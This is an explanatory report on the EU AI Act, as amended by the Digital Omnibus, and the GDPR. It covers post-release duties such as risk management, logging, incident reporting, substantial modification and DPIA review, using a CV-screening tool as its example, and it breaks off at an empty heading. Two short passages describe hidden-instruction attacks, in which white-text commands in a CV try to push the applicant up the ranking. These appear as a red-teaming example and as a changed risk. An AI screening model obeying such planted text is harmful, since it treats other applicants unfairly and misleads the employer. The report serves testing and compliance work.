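# Monitoring, logging and risk assessment of deployed AI systems under the EU AI Act and the GDPR

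## Which duties apply after an AI system is deployed, to whom and from when?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions take effect in stages. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's general law on personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person, and has applied since 25 May 2018. Together, the two laws require organisations to keep assessing risks while an AI system is in use, record what the system does, watch for failures and report the serious ones. An organisation's duties depend on its role, and their start dates depend mostly on the type of system.

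*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), usually known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act with effect from 27 July 2026 and changed many of the start dates. The main duties for the largest group of high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, though older guides still give 2 August 2026.

### A product-safety law and a data-protection law

The AI Act follows the model of EU rules on toys, lifts and medical devices. Those rules require a manufacturer to design a product to meet certain legal requirements, check that it does (the "conformity assessment") and attach the CE mark before selling it. National authorities check products on the market. The AI Act applies the same sequence to software, such as a program for ranking job applicants.

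The comparison is limited because a lift is more or less finished when it leaves the factory. The Act's definition of an AI system covers systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act). A software company can also replace the model behind a running service overnight. A regulator therefore learns less from checking an AI system before sale than from checking a lift, so the duties after release matter more.

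How much the Act demands depends on the category:

- **Prohibited practices** (Article 5) are banned outright. Most of these bans have applied since February 2025. For two newer ones, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, the start date is 2 December 2026.
- **High-risk systems** carry most of the duties. A system can fall into this category through Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. It can also do so through Annex I, a list of product laws, if it is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself such a product, and the product needs an outside conformity assessment.
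- **Systems with transparency duties** (Article 50) include chatbots and image generators. Their providers have to tell people that they are dealing with a machine, or mark the output as artificial.
- **General-purpose AI models** have their own chapter. A model of this kind can do many different tasks and other companies build systems on top of it. Extra duties apply to models "with systemic risk", a status the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 calculations.

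Most other AI systems face few duties under the Act. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) points out that even within the Annex III sectors, only specified uses count as high-risk.

The AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A of Annex I, such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Section B covers cars, aircraft, trains and, since the Omnibus, machinery. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly to these products, and the substantive duties have to be set by each sector's own rules. For machinery, the European Commission (the EU's executive) must write requirements that reflect the Act's articles on monitoring and incident reporting, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

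The GDPR protects people whose data organisations use. It applies to spreadsheets and neural networks alike, and it has no list of high-risk products. Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves the GDPR intact, apart from two narrow provisions, one on using personal data to detect bias and one on using it in supervised test environments.

### Who is who

Under the AI Act, the **provider** is whoever develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The **deployer** is an organisation or person that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. A provider outside the EU has the same duties if it sells into the EU. The Act also applies to providers and deployers outside the EU if their system's output is used in the EU.

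The provider also sets the system's "intended purpose" by specifying its use in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Many later questions depend on this purpose, including whether the system is high-risk and whether a change to it is substantial.

Under Article 25, another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or puts an ordinary system to a high-risk use. The original provider loses that status but must still help the new one. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), that help includes supplying documentation, disclosing known limitations and giving technical access for testing.

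The GDPR has two different roles. The **controller** decides why and how to process personal data, and the **processor** handles the data on the controller's behalf and under its instructions. Neither role depends on who built the software, so they do not correspond exactly to the AI Act's provider and deployer. A bank that builds a credit-scoring system and uses it on its own customers is provider, deployer and controller at once.

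### An example: a CV-screening tool

Suppose a software vendor sells an online tool that scores and ranks job applicants. An employer that receives 2,000 applications a month buys access and uses the ranking to choose whom to interview.

The vendor is the provider and the employer is the deployer. Annex III lists systems for analysing and filtering job applications, so the tool is high-risk. The Act exempts some Annex III systems, for instance those that only perform a narrow procedural task. A program that converts CVs into a common file format might be exempt. The vendor's tool is not, because it profiles people, and an Annex III system that does so always counts as high-risk.

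Under the GDPR, the employer is the controller because it decides whether and why to process the applicants' data. The vendor is a processor as long as it only runs the tool on the employer's instructions. If the vendor also keeps the CVs to improve its product for other customers, it becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis. If the vendor built the tool on another company's general-purpose model, that company is the model's provider under the AI Act and has separate duties from the vendor's.

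Technical teams use evaluations and red-teaming to check such a tool. An **evaluation** is a repeatable test of a model or system against a defined measure. The vendor could run the same 500 CVs through every new version and compare how often the tool rejects equally qualified men and women. In **red-teaming**, testers look for a system's weaknesses by trying to make it fail or cause harm. A tester could hide an instruction in white text on a CV and see whether the tool moves that applicant to the top.

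### The dates as amended

For the CV-screening tool, the GDPR duties have applied for years. The AI Act's high-risk duties will begin on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for the product-related systems under Annex I. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027.

The start date of the duties for general-purpose models did not change. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, with a grace period until 2 December 2026 for marking the output of older generative systems.

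### Do the monitoring duties already apply?

Post-market monitoring (Article 72) and the reporting of serious incidents (Article 73) are the two duties that most obviously concern a system in use. Their start date is hard to determine.

Under Article 113, the Act applies from 2 August 2026, with listed exceptions. The amended exception for high-risk systems covers "Chapter III, Sections 1, 2, and 3". Section 1 contains Article 6, which determines what counts as high-risk. Sections 2 and 3 contain the technical requirements and most of the duties of providers and deployers. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, which no exception mentions, so they have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But both concern high-risk systems, and Article 6 does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

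One reading takes the general date at face value. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a database of technology regulation, lists Articles 72 and 73 as applicable from 2 August 2026 to providers of systems under Annex I, Section A, and describes the date as having been brought forward. This reading has a basis in the text. The old Article 113 postponed "Article 6(1) and the corresponding obligations in this Regulation" to August 2027, which covered related duties anywhere in the Act, including Chapter IX. The Omnibus replaced that phrase with the narrower reference to Chapter III. Although it was meant to give companies more time, it therefore moved the formal date of the two duties a year earlier for makers of medical devices and toys.

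The European Commission's *Omnibus VII* (2025), a set of slides for the Council, takes the opposite view of the practical result. It argues that no system is high-risk while Article 6 does not apply. Duties elsewhere in the Act may then apply formally but "do not yet have practical effect", because nobody is subject to them. The slides, from December 2025, concern the original proposal, which tied the start of the duties to the availability of standards. Parliament and Council later replaced that mechanism with fixed dates but kept the reference to Sections 1 to 3, so the reasoning still applies.

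Most law firms have not clearly adopted either reading. A&O Shearman states that everything not expressly postponed applies from 2 August 2026, which seems to support the first reading, but it names transparency as the main new task for that date and expects monitoring plans to be aligned with guidance in 2027. An earlier European Commission notice gave August 2026 as the start of incident reporting. It does little to settle the question because it was written before the Omnibus, when the classification of Annex III systems was still due to begin on the same day.

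The Commission's reading seems better because it fits the rest of the amended Act. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a voluntary template. That deadline makes much more sense if the duty applies from December 2027 than if it applied from August 2026. Article 111(2) also supports this reading. It exempts operators of high-risk systems from "this Regulation", and therefore from Chapter IX, if the system was on the market before the Chapter III date and its design has not changed significantly since. Even if a tool sold today did count as high-risk, that exemption would seem to cover it.

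Still, the slides do not bind a court, and the Court of Justice has final authority to interpret Article 113. A provider that wants to avoid the uncertainty can start monitoring now, which it will probably have to do for a new product anyway.

### Systems already on the market

Article 111(2) may leave many systems outside the high-risk rules for as long as they stay in use. If a high-risk system is already on the market before the cut-off date, the Act applies to its operators only if the system undergoes "significant changes" in its design after that date. The cut-off is 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, also matches the cut-off for existing systems to the new deadline for each group.

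"Operators" includes deployers, so if the vendor first sold its CV-screening tool in March 2026 and never redesigns it, neither the vendor nor the employer will owe the high-risk duties, even in 2029. This also holds for new customers. Under recital 39 of the Omnibus (recitals explain a law's purpose but are not themselves rules), the decisive date is when the first unit went on the market. Later units of the same type and model can be sold without extra requirements as long as the design stays the same. If the vendor launches the tool in January 2028 instead, the duties apply from the first day. The GDPR applies in all these cases.

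It is hard to tell what counts as a significant change, because the Act does not define the phrase. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) paraphrases it as "substantially modified", and recital 177 of the original Act supports that reading by treating the two as equivalent in substance. But the Act defines a substantial modification as one that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment, and a system from before the cut-off may never have had that assessment. The term "unit" also suits a boxed product better than an online service that the vendor updates every week. Replacing the underlying model with one that ranks applicants differently is probably a significant change, while correcting a spelling mistake in the interface surely is not. Many ordinary updates fall between these two examples, and a vendor has a reason to describe each of them as minor.

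The exemption is temporary for high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities. Their providers and deployers have to comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design does not change. If the vendor markets its tool to city councils, that deadline applies to both the vendor and the councils. The Act limits the 2030 rule to high-risk systems, although Orrick's summary extends it to any type of AI system.

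### Why the EU delayed, and the case against

The official reasons for the delay were that the national authorities and the harmonised standards, the European technical standards that give companies a presumption of compliance, were late. The European Parliament and Council concluded that keeping the August 2026 date would have raised costs in a way that was hard to justify. The start-up association EAIF (2025) had warned in October 2025 that even if standards appeared in the first half of 2026, providers would have only a couple of months to use them. MoFo's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law firm's commentary on the proposal, cites indications from the standards committee that the full set might not be ready before December 2026.

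National authorities were not much better prepared. Member states had to designate them by 2 August 2025. About a year later, the Commission's list of national contact points showed final notifications from only five countries: Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, an overview by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. Three more were waiting for a final national decision. This is a particular problem for incident reporting, because providers need an authority to report to.

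The lack of standards is a weaker reason for the delay. The European Commission reminded the Council that standards are voluntary and that companies can comply without them. It was also preparing guidelines to make up for the missing standards. Without a standard, it is harder to prove before sale that a system is accurate enough, but an employer does not need one to notice that a tool has started rejecting every applicant over 50. Lawmakers could perhaps have kept some of the simpler post-release duties on the old schedule and delayed only the conformity assessment.

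The delay also leaves the people these systems assess with less protection. Between the old date and the new one, the employer in the example will receive about 32,000 applications. Those applicants have their GDPR rights, but the AI Act's duties on risk management and human oversight will not yet apply. The delay also gives vendors sixteen more months to place systems on the market and bring them under Article 111(2).

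Some critics object from the opposite side. The legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" because they give companies more time without easing those requirements. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reports a similar split over the EU's whole deregulation drive, which industry finds too slow and digital-rights groups think goes too far. Raposo is right that the main duties survive, so a company that waits until late 2027 will face nearly the same tasks as before.

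The table lists the main duties that continue after release. "High-risk dates" means 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I, Section A, subject to the exemption for older systems.

| Duty | Who owes it | Article | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the risk assessment up to date | Provider of a high-risk system | AI Act, 9 | High-risk dates |
| Build in automatic logging | Provider of a high-risk system | AI Act, 12 | High-risk dates |
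| Keep the logs under its control | Provider; deployer | AI Act, 19; 26(6) | High-risk dates |
| Correct a system that breaks the rules | Provider of a high-risk system | AI Act, 20 | High-risk dates |
| Oversee the system and monitor its operation | Deployer of a high-risk system | AI Act, 26 | High-risk dates |
| Assess the effect on fundamental rights, and update the assessment | Certain deployers | AI Act, 27 | High-risk dates |
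| Run post-market monitoring | Provider of a high-risk system | AI Act, 72 | Formally 2 August 2026; on the Commission's reading, no practical effect before the high-risk dates |
| Report serious incidents | Provider of a high-risk system | AI Act, 73 | As for Article 72 |
| Keep model documentation up to date | Provider of a general-purpose model | AI Act, 53 | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for older models |
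| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | AI Act, 55 | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for older models |
| Keep records of data processing | Controller; processor | GDPR, 30 | 25 May 2018 |
| Keep personal data secure | Controller; processor | GDPR, 32 | 25 May 2018 |
| Report personal data breaches | Controller, to the authority and sometimes to the people affected; processor, to the controller | GDPR, 33 and 34 | 25 May 2018 |
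| Carry out a data protection impact assessment, and review it when risks change | Controller | GDPR, 35 | 25 May 2018 |

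## What must a provider's continuing risk assessment contain?

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to set up a risk management system, document it and keep it running for the AI system's whole life. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) left the article unchanged. For products under Annex I, Section A, the Commission has to specify by 2 August 2027 where existing product laws protect people at least as well as the Act does, and in those cases it may limit parts of Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25.

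### The steps of Article 9

The Act defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. In the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, Article 9(2) sets out four steps, which the provider has to repeat with "regular systematic review and updating":

1. Identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose.
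2. Estimate and evaluate the risks under intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse.
3. Evaluate other risks that appear in the data from post-market monitoring.
4. Adopt measures against the risks.

For the vendor of the CV-screening tool, an obvious risk is that the tool ranks women below equally qualified men. A foreseeable misuse would be an employer using a tool built for entry-level shop jobs to rank senior managers. In the third step, the vendor might find, six months after release, that the tool gives low scores to applicants with foreign degrees, a group missing from its test CVs.

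The fourth step has a drafting flaw because it mentions only measures against risks found in the first step. Read literally, it would let the vendor discover the problem with foreign degrees and do nothing. But Article 9(5) refers to risks identified and evaluated under any part of paragraph 2. This broader reading must be right, because otherwise evaluating the monitoring data would have little point.

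Article 9(5) also ranks the measures a provider must take. The provider must first remove or reduce a risk through design and development, as far as technically feasible. It then adds controls for the risks it cannot eliminate, and gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training. A vendor therefore cannot just warn employers about a bias that it could have removed by retraining the model. The vendor must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups, which matters if employers use the tool to select apprentices.

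### Who decides that a risk is acceptable?

The provider must keep reducing risk until the remaining risk from each hazard, and the remaining risk overall, "is judged to be acceptable". The Act does not specify who makes this judgement, but in practice the provider does, because it owes the duty and, for hiring tools and most other Annex III systems, also carries out the conformity assessment without an outside body. A market surveillance authority can later demand the documentation and disagree with the provider's judgement.

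CEN and CENELEC, the European organisations that write the technical standards for the Act, confirm this division of labour in their draft standard *AI Risk Management* (2026). The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

The Act does not define "acceptable" either, or explain whether a system's benefits can outweigh its risks. Suppose the tool places 20% of men and 18% of equally qualified women in its top group. The vendor might argue that human recruiters did worse. Article 9 neither allows nor excludes that comparison. Even if the vendor judges the risk acceptable, a court could still find the difference unlawful under discrimination law. The draft standard has an annex on criteria for interference with fundamental rights, but it is only informative, so a provider can follow the standard without it.

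This openness is reasonable because no single figure would suit both a hiring tool and a surgical robot. However, it lets a company with a product to sell set its own pass mark. Article 8 limits the problem a little by requiring providers to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". If competing tools have a gap of half a percentage point, a vendor will struggle to defend a gap of two points. But the draft standard defines the state of the art as generally accepted good practice, which does not necessarily include the latest research, so this minimum may rise slowly.

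### Which risks can the provider leave out?

Article 9(3) of the AI Act limits the assessment to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or remove through design or development, or by supplying adequate technical information. For example, if most large employers in a city buy the same CV-screening tool, an applicant whom it ranks low will be turned away almost everywhere. This harm probably falls outside the assessment, because it comes from the tool's market share and the provider can do little about it by redesigning the product.

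How many other risks fall outside the assessment depends on the word "reasonably". A vendor could call an expensive repair unreasonable, although Article 9(5) refers to what is technically feasible and does not mention cost. A wide exclusion would also be odd, because a risk that nobody can reduce would never have to be judged acceptable. The reference to information probably prevents this in most cases, since a vendor can nearly always reduce a risk slightly by telling deployers about it. The employer is left to address the remaining risks through its own monitoring and any impact assessments it has to carry out.

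### Must the provider test again after release?

Article 9(8) requires the provider to test the system as appropriate during development and "in any event" before release. The provider must define its metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" in advance, though the Act does not explain what a probabilistic threshold is. For the CV-screening tool, the vendor might change only the name on each CV from a man's to a woman's and require, with 95% confidence, that the share of CVs in the top fifth differ by no more than two percentage points. Setting the threshold before testing stops the vendor from choosing one that the tool happens to meet.

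Article 9(8) does not expressly require the provider to repeat these tests once the system is in use, but other provisions support an argument that it must. The review under Article 9(2) lasts for the system's whole life, and a review based on two-year-old test results would be of little use. Article 15(1) requires accuracy and robustness to remain consistent throughout the lifecycle. Under Article 15(3), the vendor must also declare the tool's accuracy in the instructions, and that figure can become wrong when applicants start writing their CVs with chatbots. Article 17(1)(d) comes closest to an express duty. It requires written procedures for tests "before, during and after the development" of the system, including how often the provider carries them out.

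There are good arguments on the other side:

- Article 9(8) is the specific rule on when to test, and lawmakers ended it at release.
- The Act defines "testing data" as data for confirming a system's performance before it goes on the market.
- Article 15(1) concerns how providers design and develop systems, so a vendor could argue that it complies by building a robust tool.
- "After the development" could refer to a final check before sale, and Article 17 lets the provider choose the frequency.
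- The Act has a separate instrument for the period after release, post-market monitoring, which relies on data from actual use.

The Act seems to require providers to choose a testing frequency they can justify, and to test again when new data or a change to the system casts doubt on the old results. Its mention of frequency would be unnecessary if one round of tests were always enough. It probably does not require providers to rerun every pre-release test at fixed intervals. A provider might be able to justify never retesting a fixed program that sorts applicants by years of experience, but not a tool built on a language model that its supplier keeps changing.

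Monitoring cannot fully replace these tests. Data from real applicants may show that the tool shortlists fewer women, but not whether the women who applied were as well qualified as the men. The draft standard also expects providers to monitor whether their risk controls work throughout the life cycle. A vendor probably could not do that for a control meant to prevent bias without some testing.

The vendor also has to be careful about testing on live requests. Many software companies send a share of these requests to a new version and compare the results. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, points out that this could count either as research or as deployment of a modified system. The Act's exemption for testing before release does not cover tests in real-world conditions. Article 60 allows such tests for high-risk systems, but the provider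 needs a testing plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved. Running a new version on stored test CVs avoids most of these difficulties.

### When does an update create a new system?

A substantially modified system counts legally as a new system, and the provider has to carry out a new conformity assessment. Under Article 3(23), a change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the technical requirements in Articles 8 to 15 or alters the intended purpose.

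Providers can therefore avoid many reassessments by planning changes in advance. They describe each change and its effect on performance in the initial assessment and the technical documentation, and tell deployers about it in the instructions (Article 13(3)(c)). The vendor might plan to retrain its tool every three months, provided accuracy stays above 85% and the gap between men and women stays below two percentage points. Article 43(4) states this rule for systems that continue to learn after release. The definition in Article 3(23) is not limited to such systems, so a provider can probably plan ordinary updates in the same way.

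This gives providers what Schnurr calls a strategic choice about how broadly to write the first assessment. That breadth must have some limit. A statement that the vendor "may improve the model from time to time" should not be enough, because it determines nothing about performance in advance.

It is also unclear when a change "affects" compliance. The test in the *Blue Guide*, the Commission's general guidance on EU product rules, is whether the type of hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased. Read literally, the AI Act could also cover an update that only makes a tool fairer. The *Blue Guide* test seems more sensible, because the literal reading would penalise vendors for repairing their products. Under the guide, manufacturers also do not have to repeat tests on aspects that a modification does not affect.

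If each of twelve monthly updates widens the gap between men and women by 0.3 percentage points, no single update looks important, but the gap grows by 3.6 points in a year. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider periodic checks for this kind of cumulative drift, but warns about the extra work. The definition refers to the initial assessment, so a provider should arguably compare each version with that baseline, not with last month's version.

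Schnurr recommends keeping routine updates outside the rules on substantial modification, so that providers do not put off improvements for fear of new paperwork. That is a fair concern, although Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that gave support or input to the series of papers. The Commission's guidelines may settle some of these questions. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists planned guidance on topics including substantial modification and responsibilities along the supply chain.

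### When does a deployer become the provider?

A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties under Article 25(1)(b). Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer then uses the tool to choose staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. If the initial assessment did not anticipate these changes, they are probably substantial, which would make the retailer a provider.

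Other changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the tool for all its vacancies, or lower the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings menu. Choosing a setting is a planned change if the vendor assessed the full range of settings. Otherwise, the retailer could conceivably become a provider by changing a setting. Vendors can prevent this by locking any settings they have not tested.

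A different problem with general-purpose systems is deciding when a company that uses one becomes a provider. A company that builds a CV-ranking tool on top of a general chatbot does so under Article 25(1)(c), because it gives the system a high-risk purpose. It is less clear whether a company also becomes a provider when its HR staff merely use its general assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates' degrees. Counting such use would turn many employers into providers without their noticing, while excluding it would let employers obtain something close to a ranking tool that nobody has assessed.

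The original provider may not find out that another company has modified its system. Schnurr notes that the Act does not appear to require the other company to inform it. If the original provider clearly specified that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one, Article 25(2) does not require it to help that company.

### What if a supplier replaces the model behind the tool?

Suppose the vendor's tool sends every CV to a language model run by another company, and that company replaces the model with a newer version. The tool's rankings change, even though the vendor has not changed its own code.

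The vendor is still the provider and has to assess the change. One could argue that the model company becomes the provider instead, since Article 25(1)(b) also applies to any "other third-party" that makes a substantial modification. That is hard to accept, because the model company may not know that the hiring tool exists, and Article 25(4) treats such companies as suppliers.

Whether the replacement is a substantial modification depends on the vendor's plan and on its test results. Assume that the initial assessment allowed a new model if accuracy stayed above 85% and the gap between men and women below two percentage points:

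- **The new model stays within the limits.** Accuracy rises from 86% to 89% and the gap is 1.5 points. This is a planned change. The vendor updates its risk assessment, its technical documentation and the accuracy figure in the instructions.
- **The new model exceeds a limit.** Accuracy rises, but the gap grows to four points. The change is outside the plan and affects compliance, so it is probably substantial. A new conformity assessment is unlikely to succeed until the vendor reduces the gap. Article 20 meanwhile requires immediate corrective action, such as returning to the old model or disabling the tool.
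- **The vendor had no plan for a new model.** Better accuracy alone might not make the change substantial under the *Blue Guide* test. But a new model can alter every ranking, so the vendor would have to repeat nearly all its tests before it could rely on that argument.

In each case, the vendor needs to know about the replacement before it happens. Article 25(4) therefore requires the vendor and its supplier to specify, in a written agreement, the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the vendor needs to comply with the Act. The Omnibus added "AI model" to the list of what such suppliers provide, so model companies can hardly argue that the duty does not apply to them.

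The Act does not prescribe particular clauses. The vendor would benefit most from advance notice of a replacement, early access to the new version for testing, continued access to the old version and a list of known failures. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for contracts. A small vendor that buys access on a large company's standard terms will find it hard to negotiate, even with the support of Article 25(4).

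Some model companies may prohibit high-risk uses in their terms. This can release them from the duty to help under Article 25(2), but Article 25(4) has no such exception, and Schnurr considers it unclear whether they would still have to cooperate. A vendor should check this before building. It could also download an openly available model and run its own copy, so that no supplier can suddenly replace it. Article 25(4) exempts suppliers of free and open-source components other than general-purpose models.

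An update can also make another provider's system less reliable. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' risks before surgery and a second to warn of complications on the ward. The second system sets its alarm thresholds according to the first system's scores. If the first provider recalibrates its system as planned, the ward alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed the second system. It is not clear that either provider has made a substantial modification. The third step of Article 9, evaluating data from use, probably offers the best chance of noticing the problem.

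### Quality management and the state of the standards

Article 17 makes the risk assessment part of a wider quality management system, a set of written procedures that also covers modifications, testing, data, monitoring, incident reporting and the responsibilities of managers and staff. The effort may be proportionate to the provider's size, as long as the level of protection does not fall. The Omnibus extended a simplified version of the system from microenterprises to all small and medium-sized companies. Banks can meet most of Article 17 through the governance rules in financial law, but not its requirements for risk management, post-market monitoring or incident reporting.

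Providers have had a harmonised standard for quality management, EN 18286:2026, since 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It is the first standard written for the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) links it especially to Article 17.

The standard's exact legal effect is less certain. The European Commission's request to the standards organisations describes the presumption of conformity as covering Articles 9 to 15, which leaves out Article 17. But the Omnibus also refers to a presumption for the obligations in Section 3 of Chapter III, which includes Article 17. Authorities will probably accept the standard as good evidence in either case.

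The risk management standard, prEN 18228, was still a draft in late 2026. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) gave 30 July as the end of its consultation, while the entry for DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows that the German enquiry ran until 11 November. Providers therefore have no presumption of conformity with Article 9 yet.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional decision that allows AI standards to skip the formal vote if the consultation goes well. Comments from the consultation then have to wait for the next version. If the organisations use this option for prEN 18228, providers will get their standard sooner, but the first edition might not address objections to its treatment of fundamental rights.

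Outsiders can see little of this work, and DIN charges at least €173.40 for the draft. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman called for more openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Many companies already follow an older framework, either ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, or the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Both date from 2023.

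| Document | What it covers | Status in late 2026 | Presumption of conformity with the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286:2026 | A provider's quality management system | Harmonised standard | Yes, though its reach is uncertain |
| prEN 18228 | Risks from an AI system to health, safety and fundamental rights | Draft | Not yet |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of the AI it develops or uses | Published; outside auditors can certify compliance | No |
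| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Risks to people, organisations and society, under the headings govern, map, measure and manage | Published; voluntary guidance | No |

The two standards differ mainly in whose risks they address. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company sets its own objectives and can treat losing customers after a scandal as one of its risks. The draft European standard is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations", so the vendor has to start with the risk to an applicant who wrongly loses a chance at a job. An ISO certificate can show that the vendor has orderly procedures, but not that this particular tool is safe enough to sell.

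The NIST framework is clearer than the AI Act on retesting. It recommends testing AI systems before deployment and regularly during operation. A provider that follows this advice and keeps the results will be well placed to show compliance, even if a court interprets Articles 9, 15 and 17 as imposing a strict duty to retest.

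## When must deployers and data controllers revise their impact assessments?

A provider assesses an AI system's risks for all its customers together. An organisation that uses the system has to consider the people affected by its own use, such as one employer's job applicants. Under the GDPR, a controller whose processing is likely to be high-risk needs a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) and has to review it at least when the risk changes. Under the AI Act, certain deployers will also need a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) from 2 December 2027, and will have to update it when it is out of date. Neither law sets a fixed interval, such as once a year.

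### The GDPR duties that continue during use

Under the accountability principle in Article 5(2) of the GDPR, the controller must follow the law's basic principles, such as fairness, accuracy and using no more data than necessary, and be able to demonstrate that it does. If an applicant complains in 2029, an employer will need more than a file showing that its CV-screening tool worked well in 2026. Article 24 requires the controller to take measures that fit the risk, and to review and update them where necessary.

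Article 25, on data protection by design, applies when the controller chooses its methods and again "at the time of the processing itself". The employer might remove names, photographs and dates of birth before the tool ranks the CVs. The Article 25 requirements depend partly on the state of the art and on cost, so a controller may have to adopt a better technique once it becomes affordable. A vendor that acts only as a processor does not have this duty. If the vendor's tool cannot work without photographs, the employer has to negotiate a change or buy another product.

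Article 35 of the GDPR requires a DPIA before the controller starts any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. This includes systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people as a basis for decisions that significantly affect them. The evaluation need not be the only basis, so the employer must carry out a DPIA even if a recruiter reads every CV. The DPIA must describe the processing and its purpose, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people's rights and freedoms, and set out measures against them. Article 26(9) of the AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to use the provider's instructions when they carry out a DPIA.

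Article 35(11) GDPR requires the controller to check, where necessary and at least when the risk changes, whether the processing still follows the DPIA. Read literally, it does not require the controller to check whether the DPIA itself is still right, so an employer could pass every review by following a badly outdated one. In practice, the controller must still reassess the risk, because Article 24 requires it to keep its measures up to date and it cannot do so otherwise.

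If a DPIA shows a high risk that the controller cannot reduce, Article 36 of the GDPR requires the controller to consult the data protection authority before processing. The authority has up to eight weeks to give written advice and can extend this by six weeks. An employer that finds such a risk while testing a new version should therefore keep the old version running until the authority has answered.

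Authorities can also question a controller's own risk ratings. Rijo (2026), in *DPIA*, gives the example of FC Barcelona, which rated 14 of 17 risks as low and was still fined under Article 35 of the GDPR.

### What changes the risk of a system in use?

The GDPR does not list the changes that require a review. For an AI system, the likely ones include:

- **A new model version.** The tool's supplier replaces the language model, and the tool now ranks career breaks lower than before.
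- **A new group of people.** An employer that used the tool for experienced engineers starts using it for 16-year-old apprentices, or for applicants in another country.
- **A new data source.** The employer connects the tool to old personnel files or to applicants' social media profiles.
- **A new purpose.** The employer uses the scores to choose staff for redundancy, or the vendor starts training its next product on the CVs.
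- **A change in how people use the output.** Recruiters who used to read every CV now read only the top 50.
- **A change outside the system.** Applicants learn to hide instructions in their CVs, or a researcher publishes a way to extract personal data from the model.

New data sources are easy to overlook because the model stays the same. Kumar, in *The FRIA is coming* (2026), writes that privacy and security teams can usually describe the model, the vendor and the intended use, but are much less certain what the system can reach once it is connected to email or personnel records. On 4 December 2026 Ireland's Data Protection Commission raised a similar concern about AI agents, which carry out tasks across a user's accounts. *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) points out that connecting an agent to a mailbox also exposes the people who write to the agent's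 user, who probably know nothing about it. A DPIA that covers only the user would miss them. Several companies had planned to train models on such messages but dropped the idea after the regulator objected.

A change can require a DPIA review under the GDPR even when it is not a substantial modification under the AI Act. For example, if most of an employer's applicants have foreign degrees and a planned retraining makes the tool rank such applicants lower, the risk for that employer's applicants has changed and the employer must review its DPIA.

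The employer can do this only if it knows about the update. Article 28 of the GDPR requires a processor to help the controller with its DPIA, but it does not expressly require the vendor to announce each new version. A sensible contract would require notice a few weeks ahead, so that the employer can complete its review before the switch. Gradual changes are harder to detect because nobody decides to make them. The employer will find them only if it checks for them, for example by comparing each quarter's shortlists with the figures in the DPIA.

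Not every change needs a full review. A dated note that the risk is unchanged should be enough for a corrected spelling mistake. The DPIA matters more for older tools, because if the exemption in Article 111(2) of the AI Act covers the vendor's tool, the DPIA may be the only assessment of it that anyone has to keep current.

### When does a score count as a decision?

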